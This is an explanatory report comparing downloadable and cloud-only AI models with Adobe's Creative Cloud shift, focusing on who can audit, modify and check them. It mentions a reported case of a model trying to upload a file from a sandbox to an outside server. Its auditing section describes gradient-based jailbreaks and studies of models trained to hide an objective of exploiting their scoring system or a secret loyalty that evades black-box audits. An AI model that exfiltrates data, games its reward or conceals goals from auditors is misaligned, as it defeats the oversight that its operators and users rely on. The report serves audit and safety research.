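# From Downloadable AI Models to Cloud-Only Access: Who Can Audit, Modify and Check Them, and What Adobe's Creative Cloud Predicts

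## What are downloadable and cloud-only AI models, and which way is the industry moving?

The AI model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, plus a program that does arithmetic with them. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model downloadable, and anyone with enough hardware can then run it on their own machines. Other developers keep the file on servers they control and answer requests over the internet, which makes the model cloud-only.

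Someone who has downloaded a model can inspect it, alter it, and keep it unchanged for as long as they like. A customer of a cloud-only model needs the developer's cooperation to do any of this. The software industry went through a shift that looks similar in 2013, when Adobe stopped selling new versions of its Creative Suite under permanent licences and offered them only through Creative Cloud subscriptions. Whether Adobe's case is any guide to AI depends first on what AI developers have been releasing and whether they have withdrawn any of it.

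### Weights, training data, APIs and licences

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. They begin as random values. During training, a program has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures how wrong the prediction was, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine how the model responds. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Qwen4-Max, the new flagship of the Chinese company Alibaba, has 2.4 trillion.

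The training data is the text, code and images used in this process. A finished model runs without it, so a developer can publish the weights and keep the data private, which is what "open-weight" usually means. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) defines such models as ones the public may download, run locally and fine-tune (train further to change their behaviour), while the developer need not publish the data, the complete code or the training process.

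There is a wide gap between open weights and full open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) compares sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, the body that decides what counts as open source software. None came with the data recipe that the definition requires. This result is awkward for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source AI, and that is a reason to believe it.

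An API is the interface through which a customer's program sends requests to a model on someone else's servers. The owner of the servers usually bills by the token, a short piece of text. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million tokens sent to Qwen4-Max and $4.50 per million it returns. A model is cloud-only if nobody outside the developer's control has a copy, but downloadable models are also sold through APIs. On the day Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, seven other companies were already selling access to it through their own APIs. Many people use downloadable models this way without downloading them.

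A licence is a legal permission, separate from technical access to the file. Some developers attach very loose terms to their weights. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has what the company calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

### Three activities and four parties

People who want access to a model's insides want it for different reasons, and the reasons call for different kinds of access.

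An audit is a structured examination of a model, against a stated question or standard, by someone outside the team that built it. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing while running in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Cohere could run the model in an environment it had built and watch what the model tried to send out. Modifying means changing the model, such as by fine-tuning it on a hospital's records or removing its tendency to refuse certain requests. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists auditability and modifiability among the reasons organisations choose open weights, along with privacy, security and cost.

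Checking a developer's claims is narrower than an audit. It means taking a statement the developer has published and finding out whether it is true. Alibaba's launch of Qwen4-Max, as Stan describes it, shows how much the access needed varies from claim to claim:

- Alibaba reported 75.7 on a coding test called DeepSWE, just ahead of the 74.2 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone with an API account and the test questions can rerun that.
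- Alibaba said the average cost of a task had fallen from $4.43 to $1.67 on Work360. Work360 is Alibaba's internal test, so an outsider would need the test itself, and having the weights would not help.
- Alibaba said it had removed training data aimed at boosting the model's skill at cyberattacks. An outsider would need the data, or records of what Alibaba did with it. The weights would give indirect evidence at best.

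So even if Alibaba had published the weights, two of these three claims would have stayed hard to check. Many claims about a model remain hard to check even when the model is open.

The parties also differ in their resources and interests. The developer has the weights, the data, the logs and the staff who remember what happened, but it has a commercial interest in what a check of the model finds. A customer mostly wants the model to do a particular job and keep doing it the same way. An outside researcher wants to study the model and publish the results, including unwelcome ones, and usually has little money or bargaining power.

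Governments can negotiate or compel access to cloud-only models even when nobody else, including university laboratories, can get it. Xinhua, citing American media reports based on unnamed insiders, says an order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets the US government obtain access to certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a testing framework under the order. The framework asks developers to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities and excludes American open-weight models.

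### A ladder of release

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe these differences, and writers use them inconsistently. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes a gradient and reserves "fully closed" for models that nobody outside the developer can use. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the US Congress's advisory commission on China, calls a model closed if people can reach it only through the developer's interface. ChatGPT is therefore closed by the USCC's definition but not fully closed by Stanford's.

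AI model releases can be divided into five levels. Full publication is rare, but Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

| Level of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything published | Weights, training data and training code | The Swiss national model |
| Weights under licence | A file to download, run and fine-tune, within the licence's limits | Muse Spark Open |
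| Public API | Answers to requests, for anyone who pays | Qwen4-Max |
| Selected users | Answers to requests, for people the developer picks | The API preview of Meta's Muse Spark, April 2026 |
| Internal use only | Nothing | A model its developer has not released |

A model can have two levels of access at once. When Meta launched Muse Spark, anybody could chat with it in Meta's app, but only selected users could reach it through the API. This matters to researchers because a serious test may involve thousands of prompts, which are hard to send through a chat window.

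Access to a hosted model is also easier to withdraw than access to a downloadable one. As Khawam (2026) puts it in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of weights once it has published them. It can keep the next version private, but copies of the current one stay in circulation. Hosted access can end overnight. R Street's *Model Panic*, an essay from a think tank that favours open models, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department shut down worldwide access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns about cyber risk. (Price lists used by Mozilla suggest that Anthropic was selling Fable 5 again by August.) The next day the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM 5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, with downloadable weights that no agency could have shut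 off in the same way.

### Has anyone taken anything away?

Adobe's customers lost an option they had been using, but most customers of the leading AI models never had a downloadable version to lose. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* puts Claude and ChatGPT at the closed end of its spectrum. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, and ChatGPT has run on OpenAI's servers since it appeared in 2022. The comparison with Adobe therefore doesn't hold for these products.

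OpenAI did stop publishing the weights of its flagship models early on. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It then released bigger versions in stages and published the full weights that November. In 2020 it released GPT-3, the successor, through an API and never published the weights. It has not published its flagships' weights since, although in 2025 it released two smaller open-weight models, the gpt-oss pair. Hardly any business depended on such models when OpenAI made this change, so few people felt the loss the way Adobe's customers did.

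Meta is the closer match. From 2023 to 2025 it published the weights of its Llama models, and many developers and researchers built on them. Then, on 8 April 2026, it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said the model was available on a website and in an app, with an API preview for selected users. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from Meta's earlier open strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama, but also noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had promised new open models in the Muse family.

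He kept the promise, but late. Meta released an open-weight model on 10 August, and on 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, six months and a week after the closed Muse Spark. Chen's (2026) headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, is fair, and the timing should count as one of the conditions. Three days before the October release, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta offered Muse Wonder through its API and its coding product, Muse Code, and Muse Wonder Full only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta now sells access to its best models through the cloud and gives away the weights of a slightly weaker one.

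Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training on the grounds that open weights raise considerations of their own. The downloadable model is therefore similar but not identical to the hosted one Meta's customers had been using, so findings about one may not hold for the other.

Alibaba has moved the other way. Chinese companies build most of the popular open-weight models, and Alibaba's Qwen family is among the best known. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max only through its API and its own apps. Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights Alibaba had released. This slightly overstates the change, since Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max behind an API in 2025. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) adds that Alibaba promised smaller, downloadable versions soon. If Alibaba releases them, its position will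 be about the same as Meta's.

Money is an obvious motive for this arrangement. When Mozilla announced the first edition of its report, it estimated that open models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. A developer that has spent heavily on training has a reason to charge for its best model while it is still the best.

### How far open models trail

If developers publish only their weaker or older models, outsiders with full access are always studying models behind the frontier. People have tried to measure how far behind those models are.

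Mozilla's report uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On 1 September 2026, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. Mozilla writes in its heading that open models "caught up", which is generous given its own estimate of how far behind they are. That estimate uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a human. Closed models have been doubling that length every 5.5 months, and open models reach a given length about 4.4 months later. At that rate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

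Open models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the two groups would be level in a little under a year. However, the fit is weak support for that projection, since Mozilla itself labels it a simplified reproduction.

Other evidence supports the figure of about four months. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. The gap was 8 points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

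Newer and narrower measurements show a longer lag for open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a result from 16 October 2026 that puts them 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best of them. The lag was about 7 months in a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

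The choice of benchmark probably matters as much as the date. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the 9 benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the 8 with private questions. One likely explanation is that developers tune open models, on purpose or by accident, towards questions they can see. The analysis is older than the others and has about 110 data points, so its numbers may no longer hold, but the pattern is still a reason to treat four months as a low estimate of the gap.

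Even with a lag of this size, researchers can audit the internals of a model roughly as capable as the one that led the field in the spring. But if a dangerous ability first appears in this month's closed models, people without special access can't examine it from the inside until an open model catches up, perhaps half a year later.

### Governments have started to push

All of this assumes that developers decide what to publish. During 2026 both Washington and Beijing took an interest in deciding it for them.

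The American debate intensified in July. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for website coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Four days later, Axios's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that US officials might use regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings instead of an outright ban. On 24 July Nvidia, Palantir, Meta (whose own leading model was closed at the time) and others signed an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models", which Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*.

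Mozilla reported in its September edition that Washington had debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models and declined it. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that would in effect cut Americans off from their technology. But Zhou also describes purchasing bans and other targeted restrictions taking shape, so "declined" may be too final.

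Beijing's position has shifted more. In early July, China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as barring public release. By August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a tiered system emerging, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

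Draft export controls followed on 16 October. They cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exclude access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Open release remains possible, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new registration for it by 22 October. Under the draft, a Chinese company can sell access to a restricted model worldwide from its own servers without an export licence, but may need one to let a single foreign customer run the same model in its own country. That gives Chinese developers a reason to stay in the cloud, whether or not it influenced Alibaba in November.

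## What did Creative Cloud change for people who wanted to inspect, alter or keep Adobe's software?

Subscribers still downloaded Photoshop and ran it on their own computers after Adobe's 2013 change, which people usually describe as a move to the cloud. Adobe changed the license, so that customers who used to buy the right to run one version permanently now rented the right to run the current one.

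Adobe has since added features that, like many AI models, are available only through the cloud. Photoshop now includes generative AI tools that run on servers, so one subscription covers both software that customers can take apart and software that no outsider can. This makes it possible to separate what customers lost through the new contract from what they lost because some software runs on servers.

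### The switch in 2013

Creative Suite was Adobe's bundle of professional design programs, including Photoshop for images, InDesign for page layout and Premiere Pro for video. On 6 May 2013, Adobe (2013) announced that it had no plans for further releases of Creative Suite. It would keep selling the existing version, CS6, under a perpetual licence, which let customers pay once and use that version indefinitely. New versions of the programs would be labelled CC and available only to members of Creative Cloud, a subscription that Adobe had launched in April 2012 and that already had more than half a million paying members.

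The first subscription-only versions came out on 17 June. Membership for the whole set cost $49.99 a month with a one-year commitment, or $75 a month without one, according to CreativePro's *Adobe Ends the Creative Suite Era and Embraces the Cloud*. A single program cost $19.99 a month. Owners of earlier versions got discounts for a limited time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Photoshop's future* gives the price of the largest CS6 bundle as $2,599, which equals 52 months of full membership at the one-year rate.

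Whether Creative Cloud was a good deal depended on how people used the software. Thacker (2013), in *Adobe kills Creative Suites, moves to Creative Cloud*, found opinion sharply divided. Studio owners who used many of the programs and upgraded regularly said they would save money, and one called membership "dirt cheap". Students, hobbyists and many freelancers had been skipping upgrades they didn't need, and now had to pay for all of them.

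Adobe said it made the change to deliver new features faster. TechRadar's *Adobe snuffs out Creative Suite, turns Photoshop into a subscription service* (2013) reported that customers had waited 18 to 24 months for one big upgrade under the old system, whereas Creative Cloud members would get new features as soon as they were ready. By March 2014, Adobe counted over 500 new features that only members had received. This is Adobe's own count, and a "feature" can be very small, but new features did arrive faster. At first, members could also choose when to update and keep an older version installed next to the new one, as Thacker noted.

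Adobe also had commercial reasons. The Christian Science Monitor mentions steadier income, which investors like, and less piracy, since a stolen serial number is little use if the program keeps checking for a paid account.

Adobe reported 1.031 million paid subscriptions at the end of its third fiscal quarter of 2013, up 331,000 in three months, and had over 1.4 million paid members by March 2014. This growth is weak evidence that customers preferred renting, because anyone who wanted the new Photoshop had to subscribe. In June 2014 Adobe stopped selling CS6 to companies and governments through its volume licensing programmes, though individuals could still buy it as a download.

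### How the licence check works

Creative Cloud programs need an internet connection for installation, and after that they try to confirm the subscription with Adobe every 30 days. A program that can't get through keeps working for a while. For a company's subscription, the sequence in Adobe's *Internet connectivity, offline grace period, and reminders* runs as follows:

- After 30 days offline, a message asks the user to connect. The user can dismiss it, and it comes back 30 days later.
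- After 99 days, the message appears daily.
- After 129 days, the program opens offline one last time.

Individuals on an annual plan get the same 99-day grace period after the first missed check, and those on a monthly plan get 30 days. The period before the first reminder can be as short as five days for individuals, depending on how they bought the subscription. Customers can activate Acrobat, Adobe's PDF program, without an internet connection only under a special contract for isolated machines.

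Owners of a perpetual licence also had to deal with Adobe's servers. They might have to activate the program online, and they had to deactivate the old copy online before moving it to a new computer. Adobe also reserved the right in its standard licence to repeat the check regularly and to disable any copy it judged fraudulent. So a CS6 owner whose hard disk failed depended on Adobe to keep its activation servers running. But an activated copy had no subscription that could lapse, and it would normally keep opening for as long as the computer could run it.

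That could be a shorter time than "perpetual" suggests. According to CreativePro, Adobe rewrote InDesign as a 64-bit program for the 2013 release, so the CS6 version for the Mac was still 32-bit. Apple removed support for 32-bit programs from macOS in 2019. After that, someone who had paid for InDesign CS6 still had the right to use it but needed an old Mac to run it.

### One contract for buyers and subscribers

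The best evidence of what the subscription changed is the standard licence that Adobe (2013) was using that December, because the same document covers both kinds of customer. Section 2.1 applies to people who bought a licence and section 2.2 to members of Creative Cloud. Most of the other terms apply to both groups, so the differences between the two sections are close to a controlled comparison. (The document may differ in detail from the one that came with CS6 in 2012. The licence that Adobe attached to eLearning Suite 6, a related bundle, has the same clause making licences perpetual by default.)

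Neither group could modify the software or see its source code (the human-readable text it is built from), which Adobe called a trade secret. Adobe also forbade both groups to reverse engineer the software (take the finished program apart to work out how it operates). The only exception was for customers who had a right to decompile it that they could not sign away. In the European Union, for example, a customer might be allowed to decompile Adobe's software to make another program work with it, after first asking Adobe for the information needed.

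Adobe gave customers and independent companies supported ways to extend its programs. It licensed customers to use its tools for writing scripts, which automate tasks, and independent companies sold plug-ins, which add functions. Both options remained after Adobe moved to subscriptions. *Adobe Creative Cloud CC* (Yip, 2013), written in the week of the launch, lists Adobe's script editor and extension manager among the Creative Cloud programs. In November 2026, Adobe (2026) previewed a way for other companies' AI agents to operate Creative Cloud programs on the user's own computer. Outsiders can probably do more with these programs now than they could in 2013, as long as they use the interfaces Adobe provides.

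Buyers' and members' rights differed mainly in how long they lasted and who chose the version. A buyer's licence had no time limit, while a member's lasted as long as the membership was active. Adobe could change the products and versions included in a membership at any time without liability.

Adobe's current contract is its General Terms of Use, effective 3 October 2025 (Adobe, 2025). The table compares these terms with the position of a CS6 buyer.

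| | CS6 with a perpetual licence | Creative Cloud under the 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Secret | Secret |
| Program files | On the user's disk | On the user's disk, except for features that run on servers |
| Reverse engineering | Banned, with a narrow legal exception | Banned in wider terms, with a similar exception |
| Plug-ins and scripts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Offline use | Normally unlimited after activation | Up to 129 days |
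| Keeping an old version | For as long as a computer can run it | Only while subscribed, and only if Adobe still licenses it |
| Passing the licence on | Allowed for most retail copies | Not allowed |
| Changes of terms | Only in writing signed by an Adobe officer | Adobe can change them, and customers who disagree must stop using the software |

The row on changes of terms probably matters most, because the other rows depend on it. A CS6 buyer who never installed another update could keep the same contract indefinitely, while a subscriber has whatever contract Adobe currently offers.

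Both contracts also let Adobe audit business customers. Once every twelve months, with about a week's notice, Adobe may inspect a customer's records, systems and premises to verify that the customer has paid for every copy. Neither contract gives customers a matching right to inspect Adobe.

### The wider ban on reverse engineering

Since 2013 Adobe has extended its ban on reverse engineering in two ways that affect researchers. It now counts tracking a system's inputs and outputs as reverse engineering, if someone does it "in order to recreate that system". People study inputs and outputs when they can't open the software's code, and they often have no other method when the software runs on someone else's server. This part of the clause shouldn't apply to most audits, because an auditor who wants to know how a feature behaves isn't trying to rebuild it. However, Adobe also forbids attempts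 to discover the software's underlying algorithms and "data representations", whether or not the person wants to build a copy.

The other addition bars customers from using Adobe's software, or anything they make with it, to create, train, test or improve any AI system. The 2013 licence had no such rule.

Adobe's plain-language summary of the clause says that its products aren't meant for building AI training datasets, and that customers can use its generative tools for any other legal purpose. But the summary isn't legally binding, and the clause is very broad. Read literally, it covers a forensic researcher who retouches photographs in Photoshop to test whether an AI detector notices. It may also cover an auditor who sends a thousand prompts to Adobe's own image generator to test it for bias, because the auditor is using the service to test an AI system. Adobe may not have intended to stop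 either project, and a court might not enforce the terms, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against both.

### How Adobe has used its control

Adobe made little use of its new powers in the first few years. Four episodes since 2019 better show their effect in practice.

Creative Cloud subscribers lost access to some older versions of Adobe's programs. In 2013, CreativePro told readers that subscribers would keep access to CS6 and everything after it. In May 2019, according to TechSpot, Adobe limited downloads to the two most recent versions of each program, and to the latest one for Acrobat. It then emailed people who were still using older versions. MacRumors' *Adobe Warns Customers of Potential Legal Action* (2019) quotes the warning that those who continued "may be at risk of potential claims of infringement by third parties". Engadget's *Adobe warns Creative Cloud users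 with older apps of legal problems* (2019) quotes Adobe's statement that customers with the older versions "are no longer licensed to use them", and includes a tweet from a subscriber annoyed at losing permission to use software he was paying for.

Adobe declined to explain the infringement claims because of ongoing litigation. Reporters connected them with a lawsuit that Dolby, the audio technology company, had filed against Adobe in March 2019 for copyright infringement and breach of contract, as HotHardware's *Adobe Strong-Arms Older Creative Cloud App Users With Sketchy Letters* recounts. Dolby accused Adobe of selling products that contained its technology without paying royalties, and of refusing to provide auditing information. The connection is plausible, though Adobe did not confirm it. If it's right, customers lost their old versions because of a dispute over an audit, in which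 Dolby had to go to court over sales figures that Adobe was contractually required to report.

The wording of the emails implies that the old copies still ran. Adobe had withdrawn permission to use them, but the files were on customers' disks, so someone who needed a 2015 version to reopen an old project could still run it at some legal risk. Customers of a hosted service can't do this because they don't have a copy of the software.

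The second episode began in August 2019, when the US government issued Executive Order 13884, which restricted trade with Venezuela. In early October Adobe told its users there that it would deactivate their accounts after 28 October and that the order prevented it from paying refunds, according to Tom's Hardware. Within days it said it would pay refunds after all (Thacker 2019, *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions*). At the end of the month it obtained a US licence to continue serving the country. Adobe promised to restore any lost access within a week and gave affected subscribers 90 free days. Enterprise licences were not affected.

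Engadget (2019) mentions a debate over whether Adobe had read the order too broadly, since it targeted the Venezuelan government and not ordinary citizens. The debate made little difference to a designer in Caracas, because Adobe controlled access to Creative Cloud and acted on its own reading. Someone with an activated copy of CS6 could probably have kept using it as before.

Even Creative Cloud subscribers had less to lose than customers of a web service. *The Dangers of App Subscriptions*, a blog post by robenkleene, points out that subscribers who cancel lose the program but keep their files, and can open them with another program that reads the format or through someone else who has an Adobe licence. Customers cut off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 had no other copy of the models to use.

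In 2024 the dispute was about the contract. Adobe had changed its terms on 17 February, but according to Thacker (2024) hardly anyone noticed until a pop-up in its programs required users to accept them before they could continue working. In the pop-up, Adobe stated that it could access the content users created but did not explain how or why. Many concluded that Adobe was claiming their work or planning to train AI on it.

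Adobe published a clarification on 6 June and promised four days later to rewrite the terms. It said it had never trained generative AI on customers' content or taken ownership of their work, CMSWire reported. The revised terms came out later that month with explanations next to the disputed clauses. One explanation, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024), was that a company needs a limited licence to a picture just to show a thumbnail of it. In the 2025 terms, Adobe commits not to train generative AI models on customers' content unless they submit it to Adobe Stock, its image marketplace. Customers now have clearer protection than before, although Adobe can change that clause too.

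The most recent case is Animate, an animation program dating from 1996. On 2 February 2026 Adobe told users that it would discontinue the program on 1 March. Existing enterprise customers could keep using it until March 2029 and everyone else until March 2027, according to PPC Land (2026). When a company discontinues a product it has sold under perpetual licences, it stops selling and fixing it, but people who own a copy can keep using it. Adobe went further with Animate by setting dates after which paying customers would have to stop using it.

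Adobe dropped the plan after about a day. On 3 February, an Adobe representative wrote on Reddit that Animate would remain available to new and existing users, PC Gamer reported. TechRepublic's *Community Pushback Saves Adobe Animate* credits the reversal to the protests. Adobe now says the program is in "maintenance mode", meaning it gets security and bug fixes but no new features, and has no end date.

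Adobe backed down or found a solution in three of these four cases, usually quickly. It has many vocal customers, many of whom earn their living with its programs, and it clearly cares what they think. But they had no contractual right to these outcomes. Under the 2025 terms, Adobe may change or discontinue its products without liability, even if this makes them less valuable to the customer. Customers can also protest only against changes they notice, and the 2024 terms were in place for more than three months before the pop-up drew attention to them.

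### Features that run on servers

In all four episodes, customers still had the program on their own machines. But even in the early days of Creative Cloud, Adobe told customers in its standard licence that a service hosted on a website might appear as a feature within the software, and that Adobe could change or end any such service at any time and for any reason.

Generative AI has made such features much more important. Photoshop users can describe a new background or a change to an object, and a model on a server produces the image. Some of the models belong to other companies. Adobe's *Creative Partner Models Overview* (2026) lists image and video generators from Google and OpenAI.

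In its 2025 terms, Adobe promises not to scan or review files that customers store on their own devices. Someone with Photoshop installed can check much of this by opening a file and recording what the program sends over the network, much as Cohere monitored Alibaba's model for attempted uploads. Adobe also promises not to train generative AI on customers' content, but customers couldn't detect a breach from anything on their own disks, because the training would take place on Adobe's machines.

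A researcher can load Photoshop's installed files into a disassembler, a tool that turns a finished program back into readable instructions, and compare this month's version with last month's. Adobe's terms forbid this in most cases. For a generative feature, the installed software does little more than send a request to a remote model and display the picture it returns. The researcher can keep the picture but not the model, and can't tell from the installed files whether the operator has replaced the model.

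Adobe also promises less for these features than for the installed programs. Its additional terms for generative AI let it limit, suspend or end a customer's use at any time and in its sole discretion. It doesn't guarantee access to the Google and OpenAI models. Adobe is itself a customer for those models, so it probably couldn't show their weights to an auditor.

The subscription therefore gave Adobe a good deal of power, mostly over how long customers can use its software and on what terms. Customers used to be able to keep a version as long as they liked, hold Adobe to the contract they had accepted, and sell their copy when they had finished with it. Adobe now decides all of this. Customers never had the source code or the right to alter the program or take it apart, so the subscription could not remove them. Outsiders could in practice examine the files on their own computers, and after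 2013 they still could for everything that continued to run there.

So Creative Cloud's subscription is a reasonable guide to who controls how long and on what conditions a customer can use an AI model. It's a poor guide to whether customers can inspect the model, because Adobe's subscribers still had the program on their own computers. Photoshop's generative features are a much closer match for cloud-only AI, since the models behind them also run only in the cloud.

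## What can an auditor find with a model's weights that cloud access does not show?

An auditor who has a model's weights can inspect the calculation behind an answer and change it midway, while a customer of a cloud-only model usually sees only the answer. Having the weights helps a great deal with some questions and very little with others, and in a few experiments it made the auditors' results worse.

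### What each level of access allows

A language model writes one token at a time. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers (80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer uses its weights to turn the numbers it receives into new ones. Researchers call these intermediate numbers "activations" and the layers between input and output "hidden layers". The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

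*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of this process an auditor can reach.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to any input | Test questions, and searches for inputs that cause bad answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, often the probabilities of words | Searches guided by those signals |
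| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model | Reading and altering activations, gradient-guided attacks, fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results | Checks of the data and methods, and better-aimed tests of the model |

Outside-the-box access, such as access to training data or a developer's documents, is independent of access to the model itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but usually no training data, while a government inspector might read the developer's documents without using the model.

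The simplest test is to ask the same question many times, because the model's answers vary. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 200 tries, an auditor who asks 1,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing it. An auditor who can read the model's word probabilities may need to ask only once, because they can show that the first word of the harmful answer has a probability of 0.5%. But if the harmful answer appears only after a particular phrase, neither method will find it unless the auditor happens to use that phrase.

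Auditors can also examine the model's activations, usually with a probe, a small program trained to predict something about the model from its activations, such as whether the reply it is writing is false. They can also add numbers to the activations while the model is running and see how the answer changes, which researchers call steering.

A gradient measures how much the output would shift if each number in the calculation changed slightly. An auditor looking for a prompt that defeats a model's refusals can use gradients to find promising changes of wording instead of trying them blindly. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to test whether a skill the developer tried to remove is really gone. If a few training examples bring the skill back, it was only hidden.

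Weights are harder to read than the installed files of a program like Photoshop. A disassembler recovers instructions that programmers designed, but nobody designed the individual weights of a language model. Auditors have to interpret them with statistical tools, which make mistakes.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that an auditor who can only query a model can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all.

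Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor can collect many conversations with conservative and liberal users and find no difference, but one might still appear on the next topic. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's activations encode the user's politics. If no probe can predict the user's politics from the activations, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers, because it would have nothing to tailor them to. A probe can also fail because it is a poor one, however, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

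They also point out that a hosted product often combines a model with filters on its input and output. When the product refuses a request, a customer can't tell whether the model or a filter blocked it, which matters if someone later removes the filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

Attacks provide strong evidence that access to weights helps auditors find failures. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were strings of near-gibberish that researchers computed with gradients on open models and then tried on the closed ones. People typing ordinary sentences would probably have missed the failures that these white-box methods found. But the researchers did not have the weights of GPT-4 or Claude 2, so black-box auditors can get some of the benefit of white-box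 access as long as somebody publishes the weights of a similar enough model.

The paper reviews other people's research and doesn't compare auditors with different access on the same task. Developers have an interest in the opposite conclusion. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the European Union while lobbying in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Since then, several groups have run direct comparisons.

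### Searching for planted secrets

An audit of an ordinary model is hard to grade because nobody knows what the auditor should have found. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the scoring system used to train it, and also trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. A team limited to an API did not, while teams with the weights and the training data could find it, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

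This result is often cited as evidence for releasing weights, but it is weaker than it looks because only one team was limited to the API, and the successful teams had both the weights and the training data. If the training data contains documents about the hidden objective, a text search might find them without any study of the weights. An auditor with only the weights therefore has more access than the losing team but less than the successful ones.

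*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of up to 32 billion weights that were trained to favour a particular party, but only under a narrow condition. Five black-box techniques never detected the loyalty, even when auditors knew the condition that triggered it. The behaviour showed up only when auditors knew whom the model favoured. Even then, the results could have misled them, because an unaltered version of the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. These results don't prove that white-box methods would have worked.

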